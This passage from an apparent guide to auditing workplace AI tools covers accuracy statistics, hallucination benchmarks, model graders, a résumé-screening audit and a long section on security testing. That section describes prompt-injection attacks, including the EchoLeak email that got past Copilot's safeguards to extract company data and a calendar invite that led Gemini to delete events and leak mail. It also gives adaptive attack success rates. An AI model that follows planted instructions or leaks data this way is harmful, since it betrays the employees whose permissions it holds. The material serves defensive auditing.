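The test tasks should come from the job. For an assistant that answers staff questions about leave and pay, the auditor could draw a random sample of the questions staff sent to HR last year, including the badly worded ones. A person choosing by hand would probably pick tidier questions. Rare subjects where mistakes are serious, such as redundancy, need a separate sample with its own result, because a random draw of 200 questions might include only one or two about them.

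Experts write the reference answers before they see the tool's output, so that the output can't influence them. Ideally, two experts work separately and a third settles any disagreements. Because a summary has no single correct wording, the experts instead list the facts it must include.

The auditor also has to decide before testing what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. A wrong room number for a training course is a nuisance, while a wrong notice period could lead to an unlawful dismissal.

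The auditor also runs every task several times, as with paired inputs. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites research in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs.

### The error rate and its uncertainty

Suppose the tool makes errors on 12 of 200 tasks. The error rate is 12 ÷ 200 = 6%, but a different 200 tasks from the same job would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard formula is the Wilson interval:

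interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate (0.06), n is the number of tasks (200) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The midpoint is 0.068 and the margin is 0.034, so the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%.

If the employer set an error limit of 2%, the tool has clearly failed, but if the limit was 5%, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs to test more tasks. Testing four times as many would roughly halve the width of the interval, so 48 errors in 800 tasks would give about 4.6% to 7.9%. Serious errors are rarer, so estimates of their rate are less certain in relative terms. If 2 of the 12 errors in the original 200 tasks were serious, the serious error rate is 1%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 3.6%. Even a test with no errors would not prove that the true rate is zero.

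Repeated runs can't replace extra tasks. Suppose an auditor runs 200 tasks five times and 60 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. Treating the outputs as 1,000 independent tasks gives a confidence interval of 4.7% to 7.6% for the error rate. But the 60 errors might come from the same 12 tasks failing every time, in which case the interval is too narrow, because the auditor has evidence about only 200 tasks. It is safer to average the runs for each task first and base the interval on the number of tasks. The repeats are still useful because they show which errors are consistent. An employer can warn staff about 12 questions that the tool always gets wrong, but not about unpredictable errors.

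### Different kinds of error

A single error rate combines problems that need different checks. The examples below assume a policy that gives full-time staff 25 days' leave and part-time staff proportionally less.

| Problem | Example | How the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The assistant tells a full-time employee that the allowance is 28 days | Compare with the reference answer |
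| Unsupported statement | It gives the correct 25 days but cites the sickness policy | Open the cited document |
| Omission | It gives 25 days without mentioning part-time staff | Compare with the list of required facts |
| Failure to abstain | It invents a sabbatical allowance that no policy mentions | Include questions that the documents can't answer |

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) drew up a careful version of this scheme for legal research tools. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. They called a correct answer incomplete if it cited nothing, because it made no false claim but a lawyer could not rely on it without a cited authority. They treated partially correct answers as correct, so readers can learn little about omissions from their figures.

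Omissions are worth counting separately from errors, because an answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. They can also increase when a model changes. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one test of coding agents because it more often left out key facts.

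### Guessing instead of abstaining

When a model lacks the information to answer, it often produces a plausible guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper, proves that the usual objective of early training leads to errors even if the training data contain none. Benchmarks may make the problem worse. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks give no more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing.

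Jackson and colleagues, who work at Artificial Analysis, designed a test that penalises guessing. Its questions have short, exact answers, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and cover fields including law, health, business and software. The models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as:

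hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate's denominator leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, on half the questions it didn't answer correctly. It doesn't mean that half of all its answers were wrong. The latest rates for leading models differ greatly. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

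| Model | Reasoning effort | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |

These rates need to be read alongside accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% hallucination rate applies only to the other 42%, and it gave wrong answers to just under 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, which is more correct answers than Carbon but nearly four times as many wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but its scores imply a hallucination rate of about 57%.

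Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which weights the two equally. An employer can choose another weight. If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a correct one does good, guessing is better than not answering only when the chance of being right is above w ÷ (1 + w). That threshold is 50% when w is 1 and 90% when w is 9. On these questions, Opus 5.5 would beat Carbon only if w were below about 0.6, which is hard to imagine for advice on employment law.

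A low hallucination rate does not guarantee that a tool is useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Such a model would have ranked fourth on Jackson and colleagues' net score among the 36 models they first tested. An audit should report how often the tool answers as well as how often it is wrong.

The rate also depends on the version and settings. Carbon's rate falls to 4% at medium effort. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions, and the November figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is higher. Definitions matter even more. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post, then changed the figure. The gap between 4.2% and 51% almost certainly comes from different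 questions or definitions, so an employer should ask a vendor who quotes a hallucination rate what the numerator and denominator are.

### An audit of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues' 2024 study is a good example of a complete accuracy audit, although its results are now out of date. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, had begun selling assistants that search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and neither company published evidence for its claims.

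The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 concerned points that vary between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts, such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They registered the questions publicly before testing so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. They pasted each question into a fresh conversation in Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and also asked GPT-4 the same questions without a legal database. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and provided it only after the first results came out.

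Three people with legal expertise graded the responses by hand. A fourth, who had not seen their grades, regraded 48 responses and agreed on 85.4% of them. Some agreement happens by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.77, which is good for a difficult grading task, but two careful graders still disagreed on about one response in seven. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 37%.

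Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its responses accurate, 18% incomplete and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's tool was accurate about 42% of the time and hallucinated in 33% of its responses. The formula above gives intervals of about 12% to 23% and 27% to 40% for the two hallucination rates, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal products.

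Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because 62% of its responses were incomplete. Of its other responses, nearly half were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI when incomplete responses are excluded. Westlaw's answers were also longer than Lexis's, averaging 350 words to 219, which gave them more opportunities to include at least one false statement. An auditor comparing tools with different styles could therefore also count errors per statement.

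Many of the errors would have been hard to spot. Westlaw's tool cited real cases but reported the opposite of what the courts had decided. It once stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do on a matter of federal law. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about a fictional judge, it described a real case by a different judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that its link led to a real document.

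Some of the questions deliberately targeted known weak points, so these rates don't show how often lawyers would encounter errors in ordinary work. But hallucinations were also common on general legal research questions, and the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises.

The nearest successor is a study by the evaluation company Vals AI, published in October 2025. It gave 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) explains that the study compared them with lawyers who worked without generative AI. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers. In a Business Wire press release, Alexi gives its own accuracy as 80% and the lawyers' as 71%. If both answered all 200 questions, that gap is only just statistically significant (z of about 2.1).

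Vendors could choose whether to take part, which makes the study a weaker guide to the market. LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not join and that another large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. The study therefore can't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved. Comparing 80% with the earlier 65% doesn't measure progress either, because the questions and grading were different. The tests took place in July 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so they predate today's models.

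### Using a model to grade the answers

Running two candidate tools five times on each of 200 tasks produces 2,000 outputs, which would take one expert more than 160 hours to grade by hand at five minutes each. Many auditors therefore give the output, the reference answer and the grading rules to another language model, usually called a judge. Artificial Analysis, which does this on a large scale, uses three judges in its version of a legal benchmark from the AI company Harvey. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

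Shergadwala, who works at the HR software company Workday, tested how consistent such judges are. The study simulated two HR tools, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Four models produced 320 texts for 80 invented employees. The same models then acted as judges, answering yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it stayed under the word limit or had a constructive tone. Each judge assessed every text 90 times, for a total of 115,200 assessments.

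On average, the yes-or-no verdicts were the same more than 99% of the time, but the reasons were much less consistent. Shergadwala grouped each judge's explanations by meaning and measured the share that fell into the largest group. For a check of one word limit, that share was only 19%. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and approve the text both times. The share was above 90% on tasks such as finding two named skills in the text, and ranged from 35% to 83% on questions of tone and style. Shergadwala calls this combination of consistent verdicts and varying reasons the "stability trap", because an auditor who checks only the verdicts would conclude that the judge is reliable.

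Some changes in the judges' reasons matter more than others. If a judge gives different word counts for the same statement in two runs, at least one is wrong. But if it calls a statement "action-oriented" because of the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, both may be good examples. More importantly, the study measured repeatability, not correctness, and a judge that approved everything would have perfectly stable verdicts. The judges included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small version of DeepSeek R1, both now old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

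Shergadwala mainly recommends using ordinary code for anything code can check, such as word counts, file formats and exact phrases, and keeping judges for matters of meaning. This is sound advice whatever the model. To find out whether a judge is correct, the auditor has to compare its grades with those of human graders. Jackson and colleagues did this for four candidate grading models and chose the one that agreed best with the human graders.

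Even a fairly good judge can distort a low error rate. Suppose a tool is wrong on 6% of tasks, and the judge catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 3% of the correct answers. The measured error rate would be 0.06 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.03 = 7.6%, and more than a third of the reported errors would be false alarms. If experts regrade a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers, the auditor can estimate how often the judge misses errors and rejects correct answers, then correct the measured rate.

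The auditor should report raw agreement as well as kappa. On one of Shergadwala's questions, the verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but a version of kappa was only 0.52. Nearly all the verdicts fell into the same category, so most of the agreement counted as chance under the formula.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Experts make mistakes too, but the test counts any departure from their answers as an error by the tool. The lawyers in the Vals study scored 71% for accuracy, which suggests that one professional working alone is a poor source of reference answers. Published benchmarks have the same problem. When Artificial Analysis updated its knowledge test in October 2026, it reported revising "ambiguous or erroneous questions" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

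A few wrong reference answers can make a good tool look much less accurate than it is. If 3% of the reference answers in a 200-task test are wrong, a perfect tool would appear to make 6 errors. Wrong reference answers could therefore account for half of the 12 errors in the earlier example.

Reference answers can be wrong, so auditors usually have experts recheck every task the tool failed. This catches correct answers that the test marked wrong, but not wrong answers that matched a wrong reference, so it can only lower the measured error rate. The experts should therefore also recheck a random sample of the tasks the tool passed, preferably without knowing which tasks it passed and which it failed. The report should state how many reference answers they changed.

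Some questions have no single correct answer, especially in law, where courts disagree. Removing them simplifies grading but makes the test easier than the job. It's better to keep them and either accept any answer that the experts consider defensible or require the tool to explain the disagreement. The lack of a single correct answer is a good reason to check the reference answers and to distrust small differences between tools, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. If experts can't agree on what a correct answer looks like, staff will also struggle to notice when the tool is wrong.

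### Why a general benchmark is not enough

Choosing the model with the best published score does not replace testing it on the employer's own work, because benchmarks measure different tasks. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is another reason for caution. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* acknowledges that its overall index may not apply directly to every use case. The index mainly covers English text, and coding and science each make up a quarter of it.

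Performance on one kind of work is a poor guide to performance on another. In Jackson and colleagues' first results, the leading models in the six subject areas came from three companies, and some models with high general scores did badly once wrong answers were penalised. An earlier Vals study found similar variation within law. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, AI did better than lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them, but the lawyers were better at editing contracts and researching company filings.

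A model can score higher overall than its predecessor but be worse at what an employer needs. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, but its hallucination rate was 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

A model's benchmark score can't show whether a workplace assistant's search will find the current leave policy or one from 2019. An employer can use published scores to draw up a shortlist, then run the same 200 tasks through each shortlisted product. To compare two products, it can use McNemar's test on the tasks that only one of them got right.

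## Testing security with simulated attacks

Unlike bias and accuracy tests, a security test measures how a tool behaves when someone is trying to mislead it. The auditor simulates attacks and counts how often they succeed. Black-box access is enough for most of this work, but the auditor also needs a safe copy of the mailboxes, files and accounts the tool can reach, so that a successful attack does no real damage.

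The main threat is prompt injection, which can come through an email, a web page, a résumé or anything else the tool reads. Auditors also check whether the tool shows employees files they have no right to see, passes confidential data to outsiders, or takes unauthorised actions, such as sending a message, deleting a record or buying something. Prompt injection can cause all of these failures. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that a Google calendar invitation could make Gemini for Workspace, Google's office assistant, delete a user's calendar events and leak their emails.

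### Why models follow planted instructions

When an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email, the software combines the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request and the email into one long text. The model then generates its reply by predicting what should come next. Instructions in the email and instructions from the vendor are both ordinary language, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat them differently.

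David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into, for example, a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way. Developers can train them to give priority to the vendor's and the user's instructions, or label outside material as data, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". It acts with the employee's permissions, and a stranger's email may cause it to misuse them.

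### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product, answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* describes a 2025 flaw of the same name that let an outsider without an account extract company data by sending one crafted email. The attack got past several safeguards, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection and a feature that removes links. An auditor who tested each safeguard separately might have passed them all, so it's important to attack the whole product as well.

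Microsoft's entry in GCVE's public vulnerability database, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and states that an attack needed no user action. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 because it assumed more limited damage. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

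Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers could not fix the flaw themselves. An employer that audited Copilot that spring using a list of known attacks would probably have missed the flaw, because Aim Labs had used a new technique.

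### Planning the test

The auditor starts by listing everything the tool can read and do. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email assistant that opens staff files, reads strangers' emails and sends replies has all three. Removing its permission to send mail helps but may not be enough, because a link in the assistant's answer can also carry data to an outsider.

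The auditor then writes a threat model, which lists the attackers to simulate and what each one knows and can do. For the email assistant, one attacker might be a stranger who can send emails but never sees what the assistant does with them. Another might be an employee who wants to read the salary file. To simulate the employee, the auditor can put invented facts in restricted folders, log in with an account that can't open those folders, and ask the assistant about those subjects. If any of the facts appear in the answers, the access controls have failed.

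Simulated attacks can be fixed or adaptive. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines fixed attacks as templates written without regard to the defence, while adaptive attackers observe the results and revise their attempts. A fixed set is cheap and lets the auditor compare products on equal terms. An adaptive attacker, which may be a person or another language model, more closely resembles a determined criminal.

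### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

A good result against fixed attacks can be very misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same tasks in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected web pages read by a working browser agent (an assistant that uses websites for someone), identified those with prompt injections, and replaced the private details around each attack. They then gave 1,024 tasks to seven models in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the pages, tools and files. Each task began with the original attack. If that attack failed, one model analyzed the failure and another rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts in total.

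| Model under attack | Original attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded when it had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
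| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The fixed attacks were also a poor guide to which model was safest. Kimi K2 looked like one of the best until the attacks adapted, and then it was the worst. The last column covers attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than just corrupt the answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted these much better, which matters for an employer deciding whether a tool may act or only answer questions.

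Some of the increase came from having 64 attempts instead of one. An earlier experiment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and British colleagues avoided this problem. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes how they developed new attacks on one set of office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The model tested, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old, but the comparison shows how much a tailored attack can achieve without extra attempts on each task.

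Real attackers may succeed less often than these figures suggest, because Chen and colleagues' attacker received detailed feedback on each failure, which a stranger sending emails would rarely get. An auditor can run the adaptive test with and without feedback to see how much it affects the results.

### Measuring the attack success rate

The basic measure is simple:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted

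The auditor has to define a successful attack precisely and check what the tool did as well as what it wrote. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), for instance, was a challenge built around a simulated email assistant. It counted an attack as fully successful only if the assistant sent the email the attacker wanted and the detectors missed the attack.

Auditors also need to know what a success rate counts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the model's reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.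 An employer who saw only the 0.5% figure might think the model much safer than it was.

Even a low rate per attempt can add up. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a 2% success rate, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.1% or lower. Sending 50 emails costs almost nothing, so the auditor should report the chance of a break-in over a realistic number of attempts.

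However, the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts make no difference. An overall success rate of 2% could mean that the attack has a 2% chance in every scenario, or that it always works in 2 scenarios out of 100 and never works in the other 98. In the second case, repeating the attack 50 times in the same scenario doesn't help the attacker. Repetition also helped less than the formula predicts when CAISI tried each of five kinds of attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but if each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed.

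Adaptation can have the opposite effect, because an attacker learns from failures. Chen and colleagues' results show both effects. From the success rates of the original attacks, the formula predicts that 64 attempts would succeed 73% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 27% against GPT-5.5, but the actual figures were 31% and 65%. The employer's security staff can also block the sender if they notice repeated failures. The formula can show that a small percentage isn't necessarily a small risk, but an auditor who needs a reliable figure has to run the repeated attempts.

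An average can also hide the attacks that matter most. Five of CAISI's tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. Auditors should report the success rate for each kind of attack separately, because an employer may reasonably accept a rate of 5% for the first but not 1% for the second.

### Checking that legitimate work still succeeds

A tool that refused to read any email would resist every attack, so the auditor also runs ordinary tasks, with and without attacks present, and counts how many the tool completes. The auditor can reuse the tasks from the accuracy test.

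False alarms are a particular problem for detectors, which screen material before the tool acts on it. Chen and colleagues gave models copies of pages with and without an attack and asked them to classify each copy as safe or dangerous. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the safe pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5%, but its scores imply that it missed about 20% of the attacks, compared with less than 5% for Astra.

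Suppose 10 of every 10,000 emails contain an attack. At these rates, Astra would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 1,400 harmless emails, so many that staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Opus 5.5 would catch about 8 and raise roughly 400 false alarms. Ordinary emails may cause fewer false alarms than these pages, many of which contained legitimate instructions, so an employer should measure the rate on its own mail.

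A tool that is good at detecting attacks may still follow them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. Asking a tool whether an email looks suspicious doesn't test how it will act on that email while working, so the auditor has to watch it do its job.

### Repairing and retesting

The most dependable fixes restrict what the tool can do, regardless of the model's output. David C recommends reducing a model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to open personnel files. Blocking known attack phrases is much weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording them.

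Experiments with planted secrets support this advice. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary software, which checked each response before the user saw it and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such filters suit passwords and other exact strings, but would have more trouble detecting a paraphrase of someone's disciplinary record.

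After a repair, the auditor reruns the attacks that worked, runs new adaptive attacks against the repaired tool and repeats the ordinary tasks. Rerunning the old attacks alone would show only that the repair stops known attacks. Fixed attacks still belong in the test because *AutoDojo* (2026) found that blunt fixed attacks sometimes work better than subtle adaptive ones against weak defences.

If the new attacks fail, the defence may be strong or the attacks may be weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attacker that never had even a partial success to learn from against most of the models and defences tested. The paper warns that such a failure "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The auditor can check whether the attacks are weak by running them with the defence switched off.

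*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) shows the value of that check. It tested Progent, a defence that operates outside the model. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time and standard attacks 4.2%. But in one of the three simulated applications, the standard attacks had failed even without Progent, so the low rate there was not evidence that Progent worked. The paper also cautions that its adaptive attack may have been weak.

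As in an accuracy test, finding no successful attacks still leaves some uncertainty. When n independent attempts all fail, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3 ÷ n. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but by this formula it is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones Anthropic tried.

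### How long a pass lasts

A tool can become less secure without changing, because attackers develop new attacks that the audit didn't test. By contrast, a CV sorter that treats men's and women's names equally today will probably still do so in six months, provided that the tool and the kind of CVs it receives stay the same.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. Most of these actions were harmless, so the test measured whether the model followed outsiders' instructions rather than whether it could recognise obvious harm. Teams of AI agents devised the attacks and shared notes on what had worked.

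Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks by three older Gemini models in all 100 scenarios for at least 150 attempts. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full limit of 320. An auditor using only the older attackers would have given Argon a perfect score, which would have been out of date once a better attacker was released.

The researchers had switched off the defences that Google normally puts around its models, so a finished product might resist attacks better. In Anthropic's own browser tests, for example, added safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

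Attackers can also reuse attacks across products. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. A new attack on one company's assistant can therefore suddenly make another's less secure. For this reason, Google has its own teams continually attack its Workspace assistant, and an employer should retest on a regular schedule as well as after changes to the tool.

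A pass is still useful if the auditor states it narrowly, as in "In December 2026, this version resisted 200 adaptive attempts in each of 50 scenarios by an attacker who could send emails but not see the replies." Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one condition does not establish robustness under others. This example would not cover a dishonest employee or a hidden trigger planted during training. The employer can also use the results to choose between products that faced the same attacks, and rerun the test after each update to see whether security has got worse.

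Findings about permissions stay valid longer than findings about the model's behaviour. If the software gives the assistant no way to send mail, no newly worded attack will make it send any, so that finding holds until someone changes the software or its permissions.

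## Audits of whole tools before roll-out

An audit of a whole tool examines bias, accuracy and security together, in the configuration that staff will use. Reports of such audits are rare. One of the most detailed is *Can AI Judge You?*, a study of résumé screening that Spandan Roy, Subhabrata Majumdar and Soudeep Deb of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore published in November 2026.

Roy and colleagues audited a prototype they had designed, not a product on sale. They tested the part that assesses résumés and the controls on who may override its assessments. The audit left out the software that extracts text from applicants' files, the login system and what recruiters do with the results.

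### The résumés and the six questions

The researchers took 14 job descriptions from public recruitment material in India, covering information technology, law, hospital management, medicine and education. They had GPT-5.6 separate the required qualifications from the preferred ones and write a baseline résumé for each job with exactly the required qualifications. Each baseline had 14 edited versions, of which seven lacked one, two or three required qualifications and seven added one, two or three preferred ones. Including the baselines, there were 210 résumés.

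Since nothing else in the résumé changed, the researchers knew which version should do better. They checked this with 15 experts, who agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 judgements. This is only moderate support, because the form highlighted the edits and always showed the baseline on the left. However, the experts saw only single edits, and a résumé that has lost three requirements is probably easier to rank.

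Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged the résumés: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Roy and colleagues asked for a judgement in six ways:

- shortlist or reject
- a mark from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist showing whether each qualification was present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two candidates
- a ranking of four candidates

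They repeated each call 20 times to see how much the answers varied.

### Accuracy depended on the question

The model's average judgement should fall when a résumé loses required qualifications, and the table shows in how many of the 14 jobs it did. For shortlist-or-reject decisions, a fall means the model shortlisted the résumé less often.

| Model | One removed: shortlist or reject | One removed: 1–5 | One removed: 0–100 | Three removed: shortlist or reject | Three removed: 1–5 | Three removed: 0–100 |
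|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Scores from 0 to 100 usually reflected the missing qualification best. Some of that advantage may be due to chance. An average of 20 scores rarely stays exactly the same, so a model unaffected by the missing qualification might still score the résumé slightly lower in about half the jobs. But chance can't plausibly explain lower scores in 13 or 14 of the 14 jobs.

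The shortlisting results are worrying because the baseline résumés met only the minimum requirements, so losing any one of them should have affected the decision. In one case, a software engineer's résumé lacked evidence of three required skills: databases, automated testing and building interfaces between programs. MiniMax's average score for the résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the résumé every time, so an employer that saw only the shortlist would not know that the score had dropped.

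Scores can also give requirements unequal weight. The job descriptions listed all the tested skills as required, but in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, the drop in score depended significantly on which skill was missing. For the software engineer job, GPT-OSS deducted about 20 points for missing database skills and less than 4 for missing testing experience. DeepSeek and Nemotron gave slightly higher scores when testing experience was missing, which may mean that they ignored testing experience. An employer that considers some requirements more important than others should set the weights itself.

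The same score also means different things when it comes from different models. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the pass mark that best reproduced its own shortlisting decisions. That mark was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. If an employer set a pass mark of 60 for MiniMax and the vendor then switched the tool to DeepSeek, it would let through candidates whom DeepSeek itself would tend to reject. Even at the best pass mark, DeepSeek's scores and decisions agreed only 78% of the time, on a measure that gives equal weight to shortlisted and rejected résumés.

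A checklist seems the easiest format to audit, because a recruiter can compare each entry with the résumé. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but the share of missing requirements they detected ranged from 87% for DeepSeek to 26% for MiniMax. A recruiter who trusted MiniMax's checklist would therefore overlook most missing requirements.

In direct comparisons, all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. When it came first, those two models picked it less than half the time. This doesn't prove that they preferred the weaker candidate, because they could also declare a tie. In rankings of four, the strongest résumé was most likely to win if it came last. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for the candidate listed first, so an auditor can't assume that order effects always favor later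 résumés. One simple remedy is to submit every pair in both orders and count inconsistent answers as ties.

### Bias: no average gap, but large differences in single cases

For the bias test, Roy and colleagues made 80 versions of each résumé with different names. Some had surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, and the rest had other surnames. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting.

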